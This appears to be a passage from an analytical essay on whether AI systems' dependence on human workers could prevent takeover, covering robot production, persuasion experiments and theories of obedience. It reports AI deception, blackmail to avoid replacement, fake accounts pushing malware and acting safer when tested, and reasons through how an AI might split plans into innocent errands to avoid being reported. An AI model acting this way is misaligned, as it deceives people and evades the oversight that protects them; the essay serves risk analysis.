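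Lee's thought experiment is also a little unfair to the AI because it removes the workers overnight. An AI that planned to outlive people could spend years working beside them and try running a factory without staff. But it could prepare this way only for jobs that someone had given it a chance to learn. Collier pointed out that AIs would also need thousands of components from industries with less reason to automate than chip factories have.

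Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of material, and she thinks physical work may follow the same pattern. Lee expects progress to be more like that of Waymo's self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. He thinks companies will keep using specialised machines for most of a job and hire a person for the rest. On this view, an AI that needs something from a mine in Chile will need somebody there to do what the machines can't.

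Their disagreement depends mainly on whether one kind of robot can learn nearly any job. If it can, the tasks that still need people could all be automated at around the same time. If each task needs its own machine and a long period of debugging, some could keep people necessary for decades. Robots' recent progress at general tasks favours Cotra, but her forecast requires them to be good enough at every job, including those nobody has thought to list.

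### How long 100 million robots would take

Even if engineers perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, factories would have to make a great many of them. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra mentions current production of about 10,000 a year as a possible starting point. At that rate, making 100 million would take 10,000 years, so the timeline depends heavily on how fast production grows.

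If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, the total built after *n* years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1), which passes 100 million in year 14. If output quadruples every year, the total is 10,000 × (4ⁿ − 1) ÷ 3, which passes 100 million in year 8. Raising the target tenfold, to a billion robots, adds only three years with doubling (year 17) and two with quadrupling (year 10).

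These totals assume that robots never wear out. The table gives the year when there would be 100 million working robots if each lasted a limited time, and how many replacements a fleet of that size would then need.

| How long each robot lasts | Output doubles yearly | Output quadruples yearly | Replacements needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | Year 14 | Year 8 | None |
| Three years | Year 14 | Year 8 | 33 million |
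| One year | Year 15 | Year 8 | 100 million |
| One week | Year 20 | Year 11 | 5.2 billion |

Wear causes little delay while production is growing this fast, because most of the robots are new. But as the last column shows, once factories had built 100 million robots that each last a week, they would have to make 5.2 billion replacements a year to keep the number steady. Repairing robots would reduce the number of replacements, but the repairs would also require labour.

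An AI without human help could fail if its robots wear out faster than they can be replaced. Suppose, for illustration, that making one robot takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining, the chips and the electricity supply. The real figure is unknown. A robot that works 20 hours a day and wears out after a week does only 140 hours of work, about a seventh of what it takes to replace it, so the population would shrink even if the robots did nothing but build robots. A robot that lasted three years would do about 21,900 hours of work, enough to build 21 others and spend 900 hours on other tasks, such as looking after a data centre. People can hide a shortfall by supplying the missing labour, so a rapidly growing robot industry isn't necessarily close to running by itself.

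### Robots in 2026

Robot makers are expanding quickly, but estimates of their output vary widely. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports International Federation of Robotics figures for 2025, which cover industrial and professional use but exclude consumer and military robots. According to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 a year earlier. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* puts the total for the same six months at over 22,000. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 廖 (2026) cites a Chinese industry official's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000.

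Output therefore nearly quadrupled in a year by TechNode's count. TechNode and The Straits Times report forecasts of slower growth. TechNode gives a projection of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, or growth of about 70 per cent a year. Bank of America's figures, 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, imply about 90 per cent a year. If those rates continued after 2030, the total would pass 100 million in 2039 on the first projection and in 2036 on the second, still ignoring wear. Neither forecaster claims that growth would continue for so long.

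The totals are closer to Cotra's timetable than to Lee's, and Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he is wrong. But a robot that has been sold may not be doing a job. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that used them to collect training data. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per plant. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses rose from about half of shipments to more than 70 per cent in early 2026, so a larger share of humanoids may now be doing jobs.

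Ordinary industrial robots are far more common than humanoids. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. Cotra would count any automation of the AI supply chain as progress towards self-sufficiency, whether or not the machines look human. Lee pays particular attention to humanoids because a robot bolted to the floor still needs somebody to bring it parts. Neither has a list of every job that keeps AI running and who or what does it now.

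### People with cameras and earpieces

An AI might not have to wait until robots can do all the work. In the debate, Cotra suggests a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which millions of robots do most of the work and about a thousand people do the rest. The people need no special skills. They wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do.

Lee doubts the number. He thinks keeping such a society going would take tens of millions of people, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world's mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces. He also argues that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

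But he does think an AI could in theory run a whole society through willing people with earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything themselves. His doubt that people would put up with this supports premise 3, about refusal, and has little to do with what robots can do.

Lee's slow timetable is therefore much more reassuring about extinction than about takeover. If robots take 50 years to replace human workers, an AI has a reason to keep some people alive until then, but it could be giving the orders for most of that time.

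### Whether dependence restrains an AI

An AI that needs people to keep it running has a good reason not to kill all of them, but it is less clear how many it would spare. If it needed 50 million workers, which would fit Cotra's guess for today's systems, that would be about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Those workers would also need farmers, doctors and functioning towns, so the AI would have to keep far more people alive. Even so, a catastrophe could kill billions without killing the people an AI depends on.

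The restraint works only on an AI that needs to continue existing, so it wouldn't stop one that could achieve its aim in a single act and didn't need to survive afterwards. It might also fail with an AI that wrongly believed it could manage without people. If Lee is right about tacit knowledge, an AI could think it had automated a chip factory and discover only after the last engineer had died that it still lacked knowledge the engineers had. That mistake would eventually shut the AI down, but not in time to prevent the deaths.

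Being useful does not give people a say in how they live. Farmers once fed and sheltered millions of working horses because they couldn't plough without them. The horses had no say in their work, and farmers kept far fewer of them when tractors became cheaper. People are much harder to manage than horses because they understand what is happening and can organise against it. But an AI that needs somebody to repair a power line doesn't need that person to approve of its plans or help make them.

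Some people expect AIs and humans to keep cooperating because both benefit. People are already numerous, look after themselves and will do almost any physical job for money or a cause they believe in. Fighting them would use up resources and might destroy the power stations an AI relies on. An AI could instead make itself so useful that people would happily build it more data centres. If there were several AIs with different aims, some might also have reasons to protect people from the others.

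This seems a plausible account of how a sensible AI would behave while it depended on us, but an AI that intended to get rid of people later would behave the same way. It would be helpful, trade fairly, encourage its owners to build more robots, and occasionally reconsider whether it still needed people. We would therefore learn little from years of good cooperation about what the AI would do once it could survive alone.

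An example with invented numbers shows why cooperation might end sooner than people expect. Suppose human workers do work worth 100 units a year to an AI and cost it 30 to support, and it expects to lose another 20 a year to the risk that they strike or shut it down. The AI gains 50 a year from employing people, but it would gain more from robots that do the same work without the risk if they cost less than 50 a year, even though people cost only 30. The more power people have to refuse, the more an AI would pay to stop needing them. If the expected loss rose from 20 to 40, the AI would switch to robots costing under 70.

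People's ability to refuse to work could therefore protect them while an AI had no substitute for their labour, but it could also give the AI a reason to find one. Cooperation would last only if people's usefulness to the AI continued to outweigh the resources they used and any trouble they might cause. An AI that cared about people for their own sake could keep cooperating even if this condition failed, but then its aims would protect them rather than its dependence on them.

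Cotra suggests watching for AIs that take steps towards self-sufficiency, since an AI attempting a takeover in the near future would have to take them. A secret power supply or a hidden way into a robot factory's software would be a warning. But companies also want robots that repair one another and data centres that need no staff, and they will build them openly to save money, so an AI that wanted to become independent of people might have to do very little except wait.

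## How AI systems get people to act for them

An AI that needs somebody to repair a power line or approve its code has to get that person to cooperate. Premise 3 of the dependence argument is that enough people will refuse once they see the harm. An AI could get around this by hiding the harm or by giving people a reason to help anyway. Payment, deception, persuasion, threats and emotional attachment might all work, but the evidence on them ranges from large experiments to a handful of anecdotes.

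### Payment

RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) lists jobs on the site that include walking dogs, describing the taste of food and having a panic attack. Krook found an advertisement for somebody to assess a high school in Haiti. People who take these jobs know the task but may not know its purpose or who wants it done.

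It is hard to tell how many of the employers are AIs. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. About two-thirds came through the ordinary website, and the other 99 came through connections meant for software. How a listing was posted doesn't show who was hiring, because a person can use a software connection and a program can operate a website. Workers had even less information, since 300 of the 303 listings labelled the employer as human.

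By the end of May the labels were more varied. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled as human, 72 as agent or bot, and 31 as "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names. Users or the platforms supply these labels, so they can't establish who thought of a task or supervised it. However, people were probably responsible for most of the listings.

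Even when the employer really is an AI, it may only be passing on a person's request. One advertisement that Krook quotes, which begins "My human David", is for somebody to bring David a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona at 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar describe what seems to be the same errand as an agent acting in the physical world with no apparent human review. Perhaps nobody reviewed the wording, but the request presumably came from David.

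The listings that look dishonest are better evidence of whether people refuse. One employer offered $60 an hour to somebody who would pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings, and asked for discretion. The median pay for all listings was $25 per worker. A related listing from the same employer drew 72 applications, compared with a median of 29 for the whole site. Another employer posted listings for people to open email accounts in bulk. One of these drew 87 applications and another drew only eight. Applicants would not necessarily have done the work, and some may not have read the details, but many people were willing to consider work that should have made them suspicious.

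So far, little work seems to get done through RentAHuman. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing in two days. In Mehta and Deshkumar's study, one of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but the employer neither accepted the application nor paid. More than half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample were already marked "cancelled". Neither study found an AI using the site to carry out a harmful plan that was clearly its own.

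A well-known older case combined payment with a lie. In 2023 OpenAI described tests of its model GPT-4 by outside evaluators, whose team later became METR. The model needed somebody to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle despite having guessed the truth. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it. People often leave out the researcher's help when they retell the story.

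### Deception

The agent in AISI's test went well beyond claiming to have poor eyesight. AISI ran its hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort by a single agent. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, neither involved manipulating people. The evidence about deception therefore comes almost entirely from one agent's attempt to get malicious code into one project.

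AISI's public summary credits the maintainer with catching the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that a stranger, Sinan Can Demir, had warned the maintainer in a post after noticing hidden malware in a proposed change to a network-scanning program. Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for software projects to improve his CV.

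The agent argued with him, writing, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It claimed that it had left the suspicious code in by accident after private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a satisfied user who had reviewed the change and wanted it approved.

Demir began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer then rejected the change. Demir had assumed throughout that he was dealing with a human hacker "because it was clearly lying to me," he said in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

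People did eventually refuse, as expected under premise 3, but this depended on a volunteer who happened to be looking at the project that week and had the time and skill to check his suspicion. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer knew that somebody wanted a change approved, but not who had written it or why. Demir had seen the harm, but two fake people nearly convinced him that he was mistaken.

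The agent planned the deception and changed the plan when Demir objected, but the plan as a whole was mistaken. The agent had found the maintainer's web domain in the records of its test network and wrongly concluded that infecting the maintainer's software would get it into the system it was supposed to attack. An AI can manipulate people very skilfully while pursuing an aim that makes no sense, and the manipulation could still hurt them.

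AISI contributed to the incident by mistakenly giving some agents the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible by the intended route, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes treated its surroundings as real and sometimes as part of the test. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely, because AISI doesn't sell AI models, and Reuters confirmed Demir's account from archived messages and emails. The incident is good evidence that an AI can organise this kind of deception without anyone asking it to, but we can't estimate from one failed attempt how often people would fall for it.

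### Persuasion

Premise 3 could fail even if an AI hides nothing, because persuasion can change whether people want to refuse. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the statement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

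The best human persuaders could win £1,000, or £10 if they were randomly chosen members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics that everyone argued about. The researchers later coached 43 of them with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
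|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing which persuaders had told them false things.

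The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on donations when participants in the fourth experiment got another £1 to give.

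The fading of persuasion matters more the longer an AI needs someone's help. If it only needs a person to close a valve once, it doesn't matter whether they later change their mind. Getting people to look after a data centre for years would take continued persuasion, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or wear off.

The experiments are strong evidence that AI can change opinions in text, but much weaker evidence that it could talk people into doing harm. Most people would be happy to be talked into giving a few pence to a children's charity. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and an AI might be less persuasive when a person's friends advise otherwise. The AI had no plan of its own, since the researchers chose its aim and told it which strategy to use. Yet an AI would rarely need to convince anybody that harm is good,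 because it could get their help by making them believe the task had a harmless purpose.

### Threats

Threats differ from deception because the target knows that someone is trying to force them. The best-known evidence that AIs will make threats comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated business where each model could read and send email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

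Nobody had told the models to threaten him, so in that sense they came up with the plan themselves. But the researchers had given them the secret and left them few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test. If those statements reflect what the model believed, a model may look safer than it is in tests it recognises.

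Francesca Gomez repeated the scenario with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025) and found an average blackmail rate of about 39 per cent without safeguards. The rate fell to about 1 per cent when the models could take their concern to an independent reviewer, who would pause the decision. This suggests that many models turned to threats because they had no better option. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models rarely or never use blackmail in this scenario, although the scenario is now famous and probably easy to recognise.

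None of these experiments tested whether people refuse. The executive was fictional, so nobody learned whether a real one would have given in.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the chart-drawing software Matplotlib, rejected a change proposed by an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published a blog post attacking his character. Its anonymous operator later claimed not to have told it what to write. Shambaugh described the episode publicly, and the project did not accept the code. This is the closest real case to blackmail by an AI, although it was more like retaliation. It illustrates a general weakness of threats. The target learns that something is wrong and, after refusing, has every reason to warn others.

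Threats would work best on people with something to hide who couldn't easily ask for help. An AI that had broken into thousands of email accounts might find quite a few such people, but it would be relying on every one of them to keep quiet.

### Attachment

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users were angry, and some said they had lost a friend. They campaigned online under the slogan #keep4o, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to the old model again. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

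The campaigners knew what they were asking for, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o planned the campaign. GPT-4o's appeal probably came from ordinary product development. OpenAI used people's reactions to help train its models, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too flattering. Chail's chatbot was also too flattering.

In *Please, Don't Kill the Only Model That Still Feels Human* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Some users had come to rely on the model for their work, while others were emotionally attached to it. Lai found that anger at having no choice helped turn separate complaints into a collective protest. Customers have campaigned in a similar way for discontinued soft drinks, so this kind of protest can happen without the product planning it.

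The case is good evidence that people will act on behalf of a model they like, at least by writing posts and signing petitions. It also complicates the assumption in premise 3 that when people refuse, they refuse to help the AI, because these users refused to accept a decision to switch one off. OpenAI gave way in 2025, when keeping the model was fairly cheap and the protesters were paying customers, but not in 2026. A model that did want to avoid replacement could benefit from the same feelings without paying or threatening anyone.

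### Guiding unskilled hands

Willing helpers are of little use to an AI if they can't do the job. Cotra's thousand people with cameras and earpieces don't need special skills, but only because the AI is supposed to provide the expertise.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group achieved (about four people), compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group (about five). Chance could easily have produced this difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether the AI had helped.

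This result supports Lee's argument about tacit knowledge. It may not hold for long, though, because the models date from mid-2025 and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The participants also decided for themselves when to consult the AI and whether to follow its suggestions. An AI that watched workers through a camera and corrected each movement might get better results, or the workers might find such close supervision unbearable.

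Many useful jobs need hardly any skill. YeckehZaare found that 48.5 per cent of the tasks required some physical action, and most adults can take a photograph or deliver a parcel without training. For a difficult job, an AI could hire a specialist, such as the plumber with the valve, but specialists are much more likely than novices to recognise what a job is really for.

### From one helper to many

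An AI can get one person to help much more easily than it can get a hundred to help without anyone exposing the plan. People who refuse can expose it too. Suppose the plan requires ten helpers who understand what they are doing, and one person in ten agrees when asked. The AI would have to ask about 100 people. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

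An AI is more likely to succeed if it splits the plan into errands that look innocent. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, everyone accepts their errand, and each errand has a one in a thousand chance of making someone suspicious enough to report it.

| How the AI gets help | Chances for someone to report it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Asks 100 people openly to find ten helpers | 100, at 5 per cent each | 0.6 per cent |
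| Gives 100 people one innocent errand each | 100, at 0.1 per cent each | 90 per cent |
| Gives 1,000 people one innocent errand each | 1,000, at 0.1 per cent each | 37 per cent |
| Gives 100 people an innocent errand every week for a year | 5,200, at 0.1 per cent each | 0.6 per cent |

Splitting a plan among people therefore helps most when the plan can be carried out quickly. If they run weekly errands for a year, even people who suspect almost nothing are as likely to expose the plan as the 100 people who heard all of it. This limit matters more for a takeover than for a single attack.

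The calculation assumes that people never talk to one another. In reality, workers share information, and one public warning can alert all of them, which makes secrecy harder. But a report only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff had several warnings about their agents before the attack on Hugging Face and let the tests continue.

Helpers who know the plan can also defect after agreeing to it. They might lose their nerve, demand more money or go to the police hoping for a lighter sentence. An employer can monitor workers remotely to some extent, and nearly a fifth of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample required work, availability or evidence on more than one occasion. But a photograph of a finished job doesn't show whom the worker has told about it. Where an AI only needs the appearance of support, it can avoid the problem by inventing its helpers, as Mythos 5 did with its second account.

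People have carried out terrible plans without knowing it. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died. Both said the men who recruited them had told them it was a prank for a video. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one woman and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser charge from the other. If their account is true, neither had any reason to refuse. Krook's imagined mastermind would rely on the same kind of ignorance.

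Keeping workers ignorant of a project's purpose can also work on a much larger scale. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped produce uranium for the first atomic bomb, and most of them didn't know what it was for. The US government had guards, censors, the law and the trust of a country at war to help it keep the secret, but Soviet spies still found out about the bomb. An AI without a government behind it would have none of those advantages, although its workers might not realise there was a secret to look for.

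Some jobs are also hard to disguise. Somebody who handles a dangerous material or shuts down a safety system usually knows enough to ask questions, and safety rules often require a second person to agree. Splitting the job further can make each part look more innocent, but then more parts have to fit together. Workers who don't know the purpose also can't correct mistakes in the plan. For example, someone sent to buy a valve without knowing its use probably won't notice if the plan lists the wrong size.

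A worker who sees only one errand may see no reason to refuse it, but the staff of a hiring site or a bank can see many errands. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules flagged 52, and they judged only one of those harmless. They found that the site had no such screening. Such rules look for suspicious wording and prices, so they would miss an errand that was innocent by itself. To catch a plan made of such errands, somebody would have to notice that they all came from one employer, but Mehta and Deshkumar found a single account that had posted under three names.

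## Whether power depends on being followed

An AI that splits a plan into tasks that look harmless relies on its helpers never telling each other what they are doing. Premise 3 of the dependence argument is more hopeful in one respect, because helpers who did talk to each other could refuse together. A general can't fight if his army goes home, and a president has little power if officials ignore his orders. If all power works like this, an AI could be far cleverer than anyone alive and still be weak, because people could refuse to follow it.

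### Intelligence and power

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, came to a similar view after a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person suggested that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel accepted that he had defined power instead, and he thinks people often confuse intelligence with power when they worry about superintelligent AI. His argument has three steps.

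1. Power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get large numbers of people to collaborate.
2. The intelligence that AI companies are training into their models, such as skill at coding, correlates only weakly with power of this kind.
3. So an AI that becomes more intelligent need not become more powerful.

He supports the first step by pointing out that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, whatever they think of Trump's reasoning. He supports the second by observing that physicists don't run the world, and guesses that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract intelligence than with height. He accepts that an AI could seek power and that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but doubts that these will arrive automatically as AI systems get better at science and programming.

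Most of his evidence for the second step compares people with one another, but an advanced AI might differ from all people much more than they differ from each other. Similarly, height poorly predicts which professional basketball players earn the most, but a player three metres tall would still have an enormous advantage. Readers of Patel's essay asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and suggested that power depends on several things, including intelligence, charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk.

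Patel's evidence about countries is a bigger problem for his argument. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a country's average IQ strongly predicts its success. Many researchers distrust the data on national IQ, but his explanation, that clever people make one another more productive, is plausible without it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain built an empire partly on the work of the many people it had like him.

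In this respect an AI is more like Britain than like Trevithick, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing shared goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. Copies don't automatically cooperate well, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated well enough to succeed. A thousand copies could do the work of a research institute, but they would still lack legal authority, and soldiers wouldn't obey an order just because the copies agreed on it.

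The second step also assumes that "intelligence" excludes social skills. AI systems have already changed people's opinions in text more effectively than elite debaters did. Persuasion is one way to gain trust, but it isn't the same as authority. Soldiers obey a badly explained order from an officer but would ignore the same order from a stranger, however well the stranger explained it. An AI without rank might therefore do better by advising the officer than by addressing the soldiers.

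Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than one AI to outthink the world. His prediction is a reason to doubt that power always needs followers. A supermarket's customers don't follow the supermarket, and most of them don't care who runs it. They want cheap groceries, and each purchase makes the company richer. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants, and two centuries later it ruled much of India with an army of roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. An automated firm would still depend on other people's authority, because it would need courts to enforce its contracts and a government that didn't break it up. But it might not need any of its own, and people could find it very hard to do without the firm before it asked anyone to obey it.

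### Rulers and obedience

The idea that the powerful depend on obedience is much older than AI. In the early 1550s, the French student Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why millions of people put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him. He thought they didn't have to fight the tyrant. If they stopped supporting him, he would fall like a huge statue whose base had been pulled away.

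Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their rulers. Rulers must therefore rely on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government is useful or has a right to rule. He thought this held even for despots. A Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

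An AI could benefit from the first belief if people came to think it governed about as well as anyone else would. The belief in a right to rule would be harder to win, since Hume thought people mostly grant that right to governments and names they have known for a long time. An AI would have no such history, and might do better to work through a government that already had one.

In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt separated power from violence. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) explains that, in her view, power comes from people's ability to act together. One person with a machine gun can frighten a crowd but can't run a country with it. She saw one possible exception in robot soldiers, which would obey any order and could replace a ruler's human soldiers.

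Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a practical method in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He set out what rulers need from other people, including labour, skills and material resources, and listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, such as strikes and boycotts. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan later studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. They found that about 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

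An AI that still needed tens of millions of workers would be very vulnerable to the kind of campaign Sharp described, because the workers could stop it without finding its hidden copies or outwitting it. But even among campaigns organised well enough for Chenoweth and Stephan to count, nearly half of the nonviolent ones failed, and many unhappy populations never start a campaign.

### Why people can't simply refuse together

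Later in his essay, La Boétie gives a reason why his remedy is harder than it sounds. A tyrant has five or six close associates who share in his crimes and profits. Six hundred people profit under these associates, and those six hundred put six thousand more in charge of provinces and money. Eventually millions have a small stake in the tyranny, and almost as many people may gain from it as would prefer to be free.

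The effect of a refusal therefore depends on who refuses. The six thousand can send soldiers if a village stops paying taxes, but if the six associates turn on the tyrant, they may kill him the same day. La Boétie notes that the closest favourites of many ancient tyrants killed them. An AI that ruled through people would similarly depend most on a small group at the top, and it could afford to pay them well.

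People may also obey a ruler whom almost nobody supports. Hume pointed out that a tyrant's own strength reaches only a short distance, so people who obey him must either support him themselves or fear what his supporters will do. That fear rests on what Hume called "the presumed opinion of others", and people can be wrong about how many supporters the tyrant has. Suppose every engineer at a power station would walk out if most of the others did. An engineer who goes first will probably lose her job while the station keeps running, so each engineer waits for the others.

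A ruler can keep people in this position by making it dangerous to find out what others think. Arendt argued that terror works best when people are isolated, and that informers keep them isolated because anyone they meet might be one. An AI that could read a country's messages could do much of what informers do. It could also invent supporters, as Mythos 5 did.

Isolation can end suddenly. In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was addressing a large crowd in Bucharest on live television when people began to jeer. Many Romanians had hated him for years, but once somebody risked jeering first, everybody could hear that others hated him too. He fled the next day.

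### Leading by example

Someone who acts first may be able to solve the coordination problem for everyone else. Lou (2023) describes how a leader can convince followers that a course of action is worthwhile, including in a revolution, by making a costly effort or taking a risk. Benjamin Hermalin (1998) had earlier studied how this could work among rational people in an organisation, in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*. He distinguishes leadership from authority because people follow a leader voluntarily. Since the leader may have a reason to mislead them, they need evidence that she isn't.

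A small version of the model, with invented numbers, shows where the evidence comes from. A leader and eight followers are building a flood wall that will protect all of them. Each unit of effort makes the wall worth 1 more to each person if the design is poor and 2 more if it is good, but only the leader knows which it is. Putting in *e* units of effort reduces a person's own benefit by *e*²/2. Followers who think the design is poor will put in 1 unit, because this maximizes *e* − *e*²/2, and followers who think it is good will put in 2.

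The leader benefits from everyone's work, so she wants the others to believe that the design is good even when it isn't. They know this, so they ignore what she tells them. But suppose she works first, where they can see her, and does 6 units. The table gives her payoff, which is the value of the wall to her minus the cost of her effort.

| Design | She does a normal amount of work, and the followers assume the design is poor | She does 6 units, and the followers conclude that it is good |
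|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 × (1 + 8) − 0.5 = 8.5 | 1 × (6 + 16) − 18 = 4 |
| Good | 2 × (2 + 8) − 2 = 18 | 2 × (6 + 16) − 18 = 26 |

Doing 6 units would leave her better off if the design is good but worse off if it is poor, even though it would fool everybody. The followers can therefore trust 6 units of work when they couldn't trust her word. Three units wouldn't be enough to deter her from lying, because if that persuaded them, she would get 1 × (3 + 16) − 4.5 = 14.5 from a poor design and would be tempted to pretend it was good.

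Real followers may have simpler motives than Hermalin's theory assumes. *Leadership in Teams* describes an experiment on two of the ways he proposed for a leader to show that a project is worthwhile: working visibly hard and giving up part of the leader's own payoff. Visible effort worked more through reciprocity than as a signal, which suggests that people often worked hard because the leader had, without carefully judging whether the project was worthwhile. Giving up payoff could work as an honest signal, at least under some conditions.

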